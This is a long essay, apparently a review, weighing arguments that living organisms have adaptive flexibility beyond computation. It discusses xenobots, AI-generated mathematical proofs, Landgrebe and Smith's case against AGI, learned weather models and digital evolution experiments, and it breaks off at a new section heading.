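Roli and colleagues say that AI systems lack "freedom from immediacy", because their inputs determine their outputs and none of their actions comes from the "historicity of internal organization". An obvious objection is that this last phrase describes memory, which programs have plenty of. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are a product of its history, and the text it is currently working with adds a short-term record. Two models with different training will answer the same question differently. If "inputs" means everything that has ever happened to the program, its inputs do determine its outputs, apart from any random numbers it draws. But an organism's genes and history may likewise determine its behaviour, apart from chance.

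They may mean something stronger than memory, namely that an organism's past has rebuilt its body, while a program's past has only changed some stored numbers. This difference is real, but they would need to show that it leads to behaviour that stored numbers can't produce.

They answer several other objections, some better than others. One objection is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, finds patterns that nobody specified. They reply that a program can only find correlations between variables that its designers chose. They argue that learning from examples doesn't create categories, because someone who sees many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black". This may be right about the ravens, but it describes neural networks poorly. A network that learns to recognise photographs starts with the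 brightness of individual pixels and comes to respond to edges, then textures, then wheels or faces, none of which its designers defined.

Their argument about surprise is stronger. A chess program can surprise its opponent, but only because the opponent can't calculate as far ahead, so surprising behaviour doesn't show that a system is more than an algorithm. But the same point weakens their own case. If nobody can foresee what a crow will do with a twig, that may also be because nobody has enough information or can calculate far enough.

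Their best point is that an algorithm's goals come from outside. Jaeger argues that even a large language model has only the task its makers gave it, which is to complete text. This seems to be a real difference between organisms and today's software, but it doesn't support the conclusion that an algorithm can't find new uses for objects. In the coconut example, Roli and colleagues give the robot its goal themselves and ask only whether it can find a way to achieve it, and whether a hard corner will break a shell doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

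They call it a "quite serious" objection that nobody might be able to tell a real agent from an algorithm that imitates one. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including self-maintenance and repair. But if an algorithm could imitate an organism in every situation, all of the organism's behaviour would be computable. They could still say that the imitation has no goals of its own, but their main conclusion, that some of the organism's behaviour is beyond computation, would be false.

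In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to make such questions testable. They share much of this outlook, including the contrast between systems confined to fixed rules and systems that physically rebuild their own constraints. But they treat agency as a set of measurable abilities, including the reconstruction of affordances, that chemical, living or artificial systems might have to different degrees. They also deny that an internal purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

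### Levin and the frog-cell robots

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University argues that people who call organisms machines and people who deny it both mistake a formal model for the thing itself. Treating the body as a mechanical machine works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. To Levin, calling something a machine means proposing a set of tools for dealing with it, and experiments show how far those tools work.

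Levin attributes goals and memories to cells and tissues and counts Rosen, Maturana and Varela among his own tradition, so he is not defending the idea that life is just chemistry. He thinks those who set organisms apart trust the standard picture of machines too much, because they assume that anyone who knows a machine's parts and rules knows what it can do. He reports that even simple algorithms have abilities that nobody expected.

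This is a good criticism of the engine-block argument, which infers from a program's fixed rules that its discoveries are fixed too. It is less convincing about algorithms in the strict sense. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, and its table of rules determines every symbol it will ever print, even if nobody can tell from the table what those symbols will be. Levin also doesn't argue that organisms are computable. He agrees that no algorithm or machine metaphor fully captures them, and adds that none fully captures a physical machine either. He is willing to accept that life is not like today's machines, but he expects that claim to become outdated soon.

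Levin asks how people who divide the world into organisms and machines would classify beings that are partly grown and partly engineered. He helped make some of the best known, the xenobots, which are clusters of cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and Josh Bongard described how they designed the xenobots. A program assembled virtual bodies from blocks of passive and contracting tissue, calculated how far each would move, then kept the best and varied them. Blackiston then shaped living skin and heart cells from frog embryos to match some of the designs. The clusters crawled, and closed up when the researchers cut them. In 2021 the team reported that clusters of skin cells could sweep loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new moving clusters. A computer search found a C-shaped body that kept this process going for more generations.

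The way xenobots were designed seems more useful for understanding affordances than the question of whether they are organisms or machines. Working only from a description of shapes and forces, a program found arrangements of frog tissue that could crawl and that no frog had evolved. The cells also healed, although nobody had designed the bodies to do so. Xenobots are therefore evidence that an algorithm can find new uses for living material, and that a model good enough to find them may still leave out much of what the material can do.

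### Mathematical insight as a test

Roli and colleagues extend their argument to mathematics. They quote Andrew Wiles, who described proving Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around a dark room, bumping into furniture, until he found the light switch and could see where he was, then moving on to the next dark room. They say each such step is an insight, and "the insight itself is not algorithmic". They compare the coconut robot's task to this process. If programs could find difficult proofs, that would undermine this part of their case.

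An algorithm did this in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply at a particular moment, as light does through a lens. The conjecture is, roughly, that they can't stay that focused for long, so their average intensity over a period is much lower than their peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, and which Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in three dimensions in 2025.

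爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model introduced an auxiliary equation that was not part of the original problem and used it to construct the proof. The model produced the proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof of this kind breaks every line of argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one.

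The model runs on digital computers, so it found the proof algorithmically. The mathematical example therefore has little force, whether or not such a proof requires insight. If it does, then an algorithm can have insight. If it doesn't, then the fact that people find such proofs is no evidence that they do anything non-algorithmic.

Wiles was describing how a mathematician reaches a proof without trying every possibility, and the model did not try every possibility either. A defender could point out that programs have always been able to prove any provable theorem in principle, by generating every possible string of symbols and checking each one, and Roli and colleagues agree that proofs themselves are deductive. But for a theorem this difficult, such a search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

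Other AI proofs come closer to the engine block, because they put an existing tool to a new use. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found this trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, released results on 372 of them, including these two. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372, so most of the results took more than searching for a single exception to a general rule.

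In an earlier case, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known tools, but applying them to this kind of problem appears to be new. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Roli and colleagues allow that algorithms can recombine what they already have, so they could take this as support for their view. But they count cracking a coconut on an engine block as real novelty when an organism does it, even though that also combines two familiar objects.

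Some mathematicians complain instead that they learn little from such proofs. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported this complaint about an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more hopeful and thinks the papers released on 6 October contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could build on once they understood them. The engine-block argument is about whether a model can find proofs, though it is also fair to ask whether the model understands them.

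The proof of local smoothing doesn't refute Jaeger's point about large worlds. Mathematics is a small world in his sense, because its terms have exact definitions and a program can check whether a proof is complete. The model also didn't have to identify a problem worth solving, since Sogge had posed this one 35 years earlier. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no exact definitions, and it may have to detect a problem before it can start solving it. This makes its task much harder, but better sensors, physical models and training could all make it easier. For now, the difficulty is therefore a reason to accept the claim of practice but not the claim of principle.

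## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that living systems cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build the models that a robot would need in an unfamiliar kitchen. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher who works on biomedical data. They argue against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least equals human intelligence, but their main premise is about complex systems, which they say include every organism. They say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of a crow. They had already said much the same about bees in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021).

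Landgrebe and Smith argue that emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do, and that nobody can build such a model of a complex system. Since they regard the human brain and nervous system as a complex system, they conclude that nobody can emulate it. They also hold that emulation is the only way to engineer an intelligence like ours, and therefore that AGI is impossible. Their argument against emulation would apply equally well to other living systems, such as a crow or a neutrophil.

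Landgrebe and Smith accept that organisms are wholly physical and obey the laws of physics, but they think nobody can turn those laws into a usable model of an organism. They don't share Rosen's view that the organisation of living things puts them beyond computation. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps this core argument. Its new material includes a discussion of practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how behind most human behaviour. They think nobody could ever collect training data for it.

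### Four properties of living systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a steam engine or the planets in their orbits, which people can predict from equations. They list seven properties of complex systems, four of which are especially easy to see in living things.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's reasons is that a complex system follows different rules in different surroundings. In their example, a housefly can't adapt to a window pane and behaves erratically when caught behind one. A model of flies in open air would miss this behaviour, but a model that included the fly's eyes and the way light passes through glass might well reproduce it. The example therefore seems to be a reason to model the surroundings too.

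Organisms also need a constant flow of energy. A crawling neutrophil burns fuel as it moves, and without fuel it stops and breaks down. Physicists can describe a gas at equilibrium with a few averages, such as temperature and pressure, but such averages describe little of what a working cell does. Still, people can model some systems that run on outside supplies, such as the self-maintaining metabolism that Piedrafita and colleagues simulated.

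Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters, and the same arithmetic works for plants. Suppose the number of plants in a meadow is multiplied by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad one, and that both kinds of year are equally likely. Across a great many meadows, the average number of plants grows by 5% a year, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one good year and one bad year together multiply a meadow's plants by 0.9, so a meadow with as many good years as bad loses about 5% of its plants a year. After a century, the average has risen more than a hundredfold because of a few meadows with unusually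 many good years, while a typical meadow has about half a per cent of its original plants.

In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that no amount of observation reveals laws in a non-ergodic system. The meadow is a counterexample, because its law can be written on one line, a program can simulate it, and a botanist could estimate both multipliers from a few decades of counts. Landgrebe and Smith call the gamble a simple example that does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make real complex systems impossible to model.

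The last property is that the variables change. A child who learns to walk and then to swim can move in ways that earlier descriptions of the child's movements left out, and a lineage can evolve organs that its ancestors lacked. A model has a fixed set of variables, so Landgrebe and Smith expect it to go wrong when new ones appear. The reply is similar to the reply to the claim that nobody can list an object's uses in advance. A description in terms of muscles, joints and nerves needs no new variables when the child learns to swim. For evolution, a modeller might have to describe molecules. Nobody could measure them all, but that doesn't make the mathematics impossible.

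### Whether an emulation has to be exact

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the book demands too much. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) quotes the book's statements that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for AGI and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and he sees no reason why machines must be. Landgrebe and Smith replied that perfection plays no role in their argument. Their definition of an adequate model allows errors that don't matter for the model's purpose.

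How accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) distinguishes a model of one particular brain or hurricane from a model of brains or hurricanes in general. He grants that nobody can predict far ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. But a simulated hurricane can still do the kinds of things that hurricanes do. This is the more relevant standard for adaptive flexibility, including that of a neutrophil. Similarly, a cloned mouse is still a mouse even though it can't be used to predict what its twin will do next.

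Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict the open environment around it. This is true, but a real brain can't predict its environment very well either. Simon points out that people who can't predict the weather pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If organisms manage with rough rules like this, a program might too.

The step from "nobody can model it" to "nobody can engineer it" is also doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith say that whenever a device works, there is or could be a mathematical model that describes it almost exactly. But people can have the device long before they have the model. They bred dogs and brewed beer for thousands of years without a theory of either. Neural networks are somewhat similar, since the engineers who train them often can't explain the result. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network itself as a model. If so,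 their claim that nobody can build a model implies that training will also fail, and they need a separate argument for that.

### Weather forecasts

Landgrebe and Smith themselves count the weather as a complex system. They call a forecast a partial emulation of the weather in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), and note in their 2021 paper that forecasts are never accurate over longer periods. The sun drives the weather, which never exactly repeats itself, yet forecasts are useful days ahead.

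A traditional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. Forecasters estimate the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each box from measurements. A computer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how these change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation to reach later times. Small errors in the starting values grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. If errors double every two days, for example, halving the initial error extends the forecast by only two days, and extending it by 20 days requires an initial error about a thousand times smaller. Forecasts have still gained roughly a day of useful range per decade. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that errors in the smallest eddies grow so fast that no improvement in measurement could extend forecasts of daily weather much past two weeks.

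A weather model can keep producing realistic weather after its forecasts stop matching the actual weather. No model can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now. But when the same kind of model runs for months, it still produces fronts and storms of realistic size and frequency, and climate scientists rely on this.

Newer forecasting models learn from data. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this using its own predictions until it reaches ten days. Nobody gave it the equations for moving air, although the records it learned from came partly from a physics-based model. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model alongside its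 traditional one, and reported that the learned model did up to 20% better on some measures. By the end of that year the US weather service was running a model adapted from GraphCast.

This success matters because of Landgrebe and Smith's argument about learning. A learning program adjusts its settings until its average error on the training examples is small. That average reliably predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Organisms and their surroundings keep changing, so a small training error doesn't guarantee small errors later. Defenders of neural networks often cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the theorem assumes a fixed function and doesn't show that training will find the right network.

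But a program without a guarantee may still work. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a weather model on data without tropical cyclones of category 3 or above, then had it forecast category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, however, the model had some success with category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Landgrebe and Smith are right that learned models can fail badly on events unlike their training data. But the models seem to fail less badly when the new events share causes with the old ones, and living things share many biological mechanisms.

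Their own predictions about language have done worse. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith argued that recorded conversations could never be adequate training data, and called a program that could respond spontaneously over a longer period "unreachable". Chatbots now do this routinely. In their paper of 9 October 2026, they still expected models to be unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. Nine days later, OpenAI's model produced its proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Landgrebe and Smith make a reasonable case against trusting test scores. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from a popular programming test, and leading models could reproduce some of the test's answers from memory. But the model couldn't have memorised its proof of the conjecture, because no proof existed before then.

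### Practical and logical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith say they mainly use "impossible" in the mathematical sense, as in the claim that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. Rapaport's most important criticism is that they never offer a proof of that kind. To prove that no program solves the halting problem, one assumes that some program does and derives a contradiction. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the known kinds of model and explain why each fails for complex systems. At best, this shows that nobody knows how to model such systems today. Rapaport notes that they often limit their claims to current methods, as when they write that "any existing form of mathematics" is inadequate for the nervous system.

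The survey of known methods may also be incomplete. The book lists three kinds of logic that computers can handle, and Rapaport easily adds three more, including one that AI researchers at his and Smith's university studied for about 40 years.

Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics might help. They say it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human mathematical ability is limited to regularities, probably for biological reasons, and that complex systems are irregular. They don't prove this conjecture about human ability.

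Rapaport had also asked what turbulence, one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples, has to do with thinking. They answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence. But blood flows smoothly through the smallest vessels, and Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that the exact pattern of eddies elsewhere affects what a person thinks or does.

In their latest paper, Landgrebe and Smith largely concede Rapaport's distinction. They write that they are not claiming a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known", but that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. They still call AGI mathematically impossible, but here they defend a claim about what is possible in practice.

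Landgrebe and Smith say that to simulate a brain exactly, someone would have to specify the initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ particles. Nobody is likely to do that, but forecasters model the atmosphere without tracking any of its roughly 10⁴⁴ molecules individually, because wind, pressure, temperature and humidity follow usable equations of their own. Biologists rarely have equations as good. Landgrebe and Smith note that the standard textbook of neuroscience runs to 1,696 pages and contains almost no mathematics. They allow a few exceptions, such as models of some features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act. This lack of equations is better evidence for their view than non-ergodicity, because the weather is also non-ergodic and can still be modelled.

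As a claim about what is possible in practice, the argument makes it very plausible that nobody will ever predict in detail what a particular animal will do months from now. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking that nobody could simulate an animal that adapts as well as others of its species. To build such a simulation, modellers would have to find out which details of the animal's cells affect its behaviour and which they can ignore. Weather forecasters have worked out which details of the air they can ignore, but nobody yet knows how much detail a model of even a simple animal would need.

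## Whether evolution inside a computer runs out of novelty

Modellers can write a simple program that copies itself, let it evolve, and see whether anything complicated develops. Unlike copying an existing animal, this needs no measurements of cells or nerves, and it tests the slowest and most powerful form of adaptation. If evolution in a computer kept producing new kinds of things, as evolution on Earth has, it would be much harder to defend the claim that computers can't, in principle, match the adaptive flexibility of living things. Researchers have usually seen a burst of novelty followed by a plateau.

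The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early system, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself into free space in a computer's memory, and he made the copying slightly unreliable. The copies took turns using the processor, and when memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest ones, so programs that copied themselves faster tended to leave more descendants. Parasites soon evolved, though Ray hadn't written any. They had only 45 instructions and no copying code of their own, so they used their neighbours' code.

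Avida, a later system, works in a similar way, but it also lets programs earn extra processor time by solving logic problems.

### How a complex function evolved in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how evolution can produce a function that needs many parts working together. Each organism was a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A run began with 3,600 identical ancestors, which filled all the available space, so each offspring replaced an existing organism. Copying got about one instruction in 400 wrong, and occasionally added or dropped one.

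The organisms could read in strings of 32 ones and zeros and put out new strings. An organism that output the right answer to one of nine logic functions, with every digit correct, ran faster from then on. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise, and EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The two easiest functions doubled an organism's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

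The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tried about 21 million different programs each, on average, compared with 12 million in the populations with all nine rewards. EQU evolved only where simpler functions were also rewarded, because selection then preserved pieces of code that later programs could reuse to perform EQU. No particular simpler function was essential.

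In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced the winning line back to the ancestor, mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. The mutation just before it had destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but EQU depended on that mutation and disappeared when the researchers reversed it. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them removed the function.

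Different populations evolved different ways to compute EQU, and the researchers had not specified any of them. But the researchers had decided in advance to reward EQU. The winning lineage could perform all nine functions from its 306th step onwards, and after that it could improve its fitness only by copying itself more efficiently.

### A new food for *E. coli*

Lenski had started a similar experiment with real bacteria in 1988. Twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* live in flasks of dilute glucose. Every day someone moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. A typical population's fitness rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations, although twenty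 years ago a biologist might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand.

The flasks also contain citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a 1950 recipe, which used extra citrate to help penicillin kill bacteria and which later laboratories never changed. *E. coli* can't normally take in citrate when oxygen is present, but after about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve populations were able to do so.

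The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell and lets another substance, succinate, out. The gene was inactive when oxygen was present. Then a copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. This gave the bacteria an advantage of only about 2%. A further mutation activated a protein that brings the lost succinate back in, and by 33,000 generations bacteria with both changes had taken over the population.

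To find out why this took so long, Leon and colleagues put an active copy of the citrate gene into earlier bacteria from the same population. It raised the original ancestor's fitness by about 1%, too little to compete with the better mutations available at the time. It reduced fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, by more than 20% in five of them. Citrate use became likely only after further mutations had made the gene useful again and competition had slowed.

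Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that citrate use depended on a rare sequence of earlier mutations. When they gave a different strain of *E. coli* citrate as its only food, it evolved the ability to live on citrate within 12 to 100 generations. Citrate use also evolved within a week or two in a mixture of glucose and citrate when they transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. They point out that Lenski's strain, unlike theirs, has a broken gene for sensing succinate. Their results suggest that the choice of strain and the daily transfers contributed a lot to the long wait. But the bacteria in both laboratories evolved citrate use by activating the same gene in much the same way.

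### What a simulation would need

In *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria* (2016), Großkopf, Consuegra and colleagues simulated Lenski's experiment. Their virtual bacteria had 95 chemical reactions, and mutations changed how fast they took in oxygen and each of 14 foods. Some became better at taking in glucose and released acetate as waste. Others then evolved to live mainly on the acetate, which had not been in the flask at the start. One of the twelve real populations had also split into two lineages, and the researchers found that one released acetate and the other was much better at consuming it.

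The simulation therefore predicted something real, but evolution in it stopped after about 2,000 generations because no new mutant could displace the two established types. It could never have produced citrate use, since citrate was not one of the 14 foods.

Adding citrate to the list would give away the answer, but a modeller could instead add the mechanisms that let bacteria evolve to use it. The model would need genes with positions on a chromosome, switches that respond to oxygen, copying errors that duplicate and move stretches of DNA, and a transport protein that accepts citrate. Real *E. coli* had all of these before the experiment began. The virtual bacteria already had citrate inside them as part of their normal metabolism and lacked only a way to take it in. In the extended model, citrate use could arise from one of an enormous number of possible rearrangements, without anyone having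 to list it.

Evolving a transport protein for a substance that no existing protein can carry would be harder to simulate. The model would have to calculate how a change in a protein's sequence alters its shape and what it binds to. This would take far more computing, but the model would still be calculating from rules that aren't specific to that substance.

### Why digital evolution stalls

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think that adding detail can't solve the problem. They argue that Avida's organisms can exploit a "new" source of food only because the programmers made it a potential food when they set up the simulation. They say that every evolutionary simulation so far has got stuck at some level of complexity, and they explain this with their argument about affordances, which holds that a program's possibilities are fixed at the start.

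A fixed set of possibilities doesn't have to run out. The axioms of arithmetic determine every theorem that follows from them, yet mathematicians are still finding new ones. Avida allows about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ programs of 50 instructions, and programs can also grow longer. A population that tried 12 million of them had tested only a tiny fraction, so a lack of untried programs can't explain why it stalled. It probably stalled because the simulated world offered no reward for most of them.

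Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, notes that many virtual worlds are poor in this way, often just a flat grid with scattered resources that renew by a fixed rule. On Earth, organisms change their surroundings, which creates new problems and opportunities for other organisms. Living things have even produced new kinds of rock, such as limestone. The acetate in the simulation by Großkopf and colleagues is a small example of this feedback, and it led to the simulation's most interesting result.

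Some evidence suggests that richer worlds delay the plateau. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses AdA, a program that learned to play games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. It had 25 billion possible tasks, but its stream of new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. A larger neural network and more tasks each allowed AdA to cope with a wider range of worlds. Another system, POET, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that must cross them. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stall once the walkers can cross every kind of terrain that its settings can describe.

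Digital populations are also tiny, and the runs are short. A run of the 2003 Avida experiment included about 57 million births, assuming the organisms reproduced at the ancestor's rate. Minnich and Hovde estimate that about 10¹⁴ bacteria, nearly two million times as many, had lived by the time *E. coli* could fully use citrate. If the bacterial experiment had stopped after 30,000 generations, no population would have used citrate, and researchers might have concluded that none ever would. Computing power is limited, and more detailed simulations need more of it. Großkopf and colleagues needed over 20 days on a high-performance computer, and letting mutations affect every reaction slowed the simulation more than tenfold.

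The plateaus are weak evidence for Roli and colleagues' view, because small worlds and short runs would produce plateaus even if that view were false. But none of this shows that a large enough simulation would keep producing novelty forever.

### Programs that build their own readers

Avida's possibilities are also fixed because a mutation can replace one instruction with another but can't change what an instruction does. The software that runs the organisms determines that. In a cell, genes have a meaning only because of the machinery that reads them, and that machinery is itself a product of the genes. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee called this loop semantic closure. Because of this loop, evolution can change how a cell reads its genes as well as the genes themselves.

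Software can have this loop too. In 2017 Stepney and two colleagues tried to build it in Stringmol, a system in which short programs bind to one another and run. They gave it the same basic plan as von Neumann's automaton, with coded instructions that the system both follows and copies. Stepney reports that evolution in Stringmol produced several cases of semantic closure, in which different parts of the plan could mutate and still work together. The same plan did worse in Avida, where it tended to degenerate into a program that only copied itself, and in Tierra, where it couldn't withstand mutations. Stepney thinks Stringmol may have succeeded because its rules are more forgiving.

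Stringmol still has a bottom layer of instructions that never change, but cells also have a fixed bottom layer, since no mutation alters the laws of chemistry. A critic who objects to Stringmol on these grounds would need to explain why a fixed bottom layer limits evolution in software but not in a cell.

Programmers don't have to write the first self-copying program. In 2024 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer with random programs that could overwrite one another, and self-copying programs appeared, although nothing in the system rewarded copying. But Stepney accepts that nobody has yet built virtual life that meets all of her requirements, which include open-ended adaptation.

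### What counts as open-ended

Whether a system has run out of novelty depends on what counts as new. Stepney describes a definition by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that judges novelty against a model of the system. A new example of something already in the model is only a variation. An innovation adds a new kind of thing to the model, and a transformation requires new concepts. An open-ended system keeps producing innovations and transformations. Stepney infers that many simulations with fixed code can't be open-ended, and that a program would need to rewrite itself at a deep level to be so.

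Under this definition, whether bacteria count as open-ended depends on how much a biologist put into the model beforehand. Citrate use is an innovation relative to a model with 14 foods, but only variation relative to one that covers every possible rearrangement of the *E. coli* genome.

Hughes and colleagues base their definition on an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

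- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning, something harder to predict always lies ahead.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier items makes the later ones easier to predict.

A television that shows only static fails the test of novelty because, once the observer has learned that the dots are random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the present one. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays surprising, but it fails the test of learnability because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. A series of ever better aircraft designs could pass both tests for an engineering student. But a mouse couldn't learn from the designs, and a being that already knew everything about aircraft would find nothing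 new in them.

The definition also allows a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended to a human observer for about a month. They also count AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier strategies. The rules of Go stayed the same, so by this definition a system with fixed rules can be open-ended, at least for as long as people are likely to watch it.

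Roli and colleagues could reply, as they could about the hide-and-seek players, that every strategy was implicit in the rules. But no program could avoid a plateau by that standard, so the plateaus in Tierra and Avida would not be evidence of anything. The definition by Hughes and colleagues at least allows the question to be tested by experiment.

### Evolution with language models

Random mutation is an inefficient way to improve a program, because most changes do nothing or break it. Hughes and colleagues suggested using language models to propose the changes instead. A model trained on a lot of human-written code can make larger changes that still have a good chance of working, and it can also predict which results people would find interesting.

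To use Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, people supply a starting program and a way to score it automatically. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and suggests changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the new versions and uses the better ones in the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

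The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in the same month, applies the idea to the program that does the improving. It is a coding assistant that rewrites its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive. Later versions can descend from any version in the archive, even a mediocre one, so a change that doesn't help at first can still lead to improvements later. Over 80 rounds, the assistant's score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%.

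These systems are much better than Avida at finding useful programs, but they don't settle whether evolution in a computer must plateau. AlphaEvolve depends on people for its problems and its scoring, much as Avida's organisms depended on a list of nine functions. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the code around its language model but not the model itself, and its test score can't rise above 100%. It could keep producing new kinds of assistant after reaching that score, but the test wouldn't measure any further progress.

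A longer run would provide better evidence, especially if the system also generated its own problems, but even a very long run would show only that the system hadn't plateaued by the end. The *E. coli* experiment has the same limitation, and nobody takes that as a sign that bacteria will soon run out of novelty.

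## Simulating a worm and a fly

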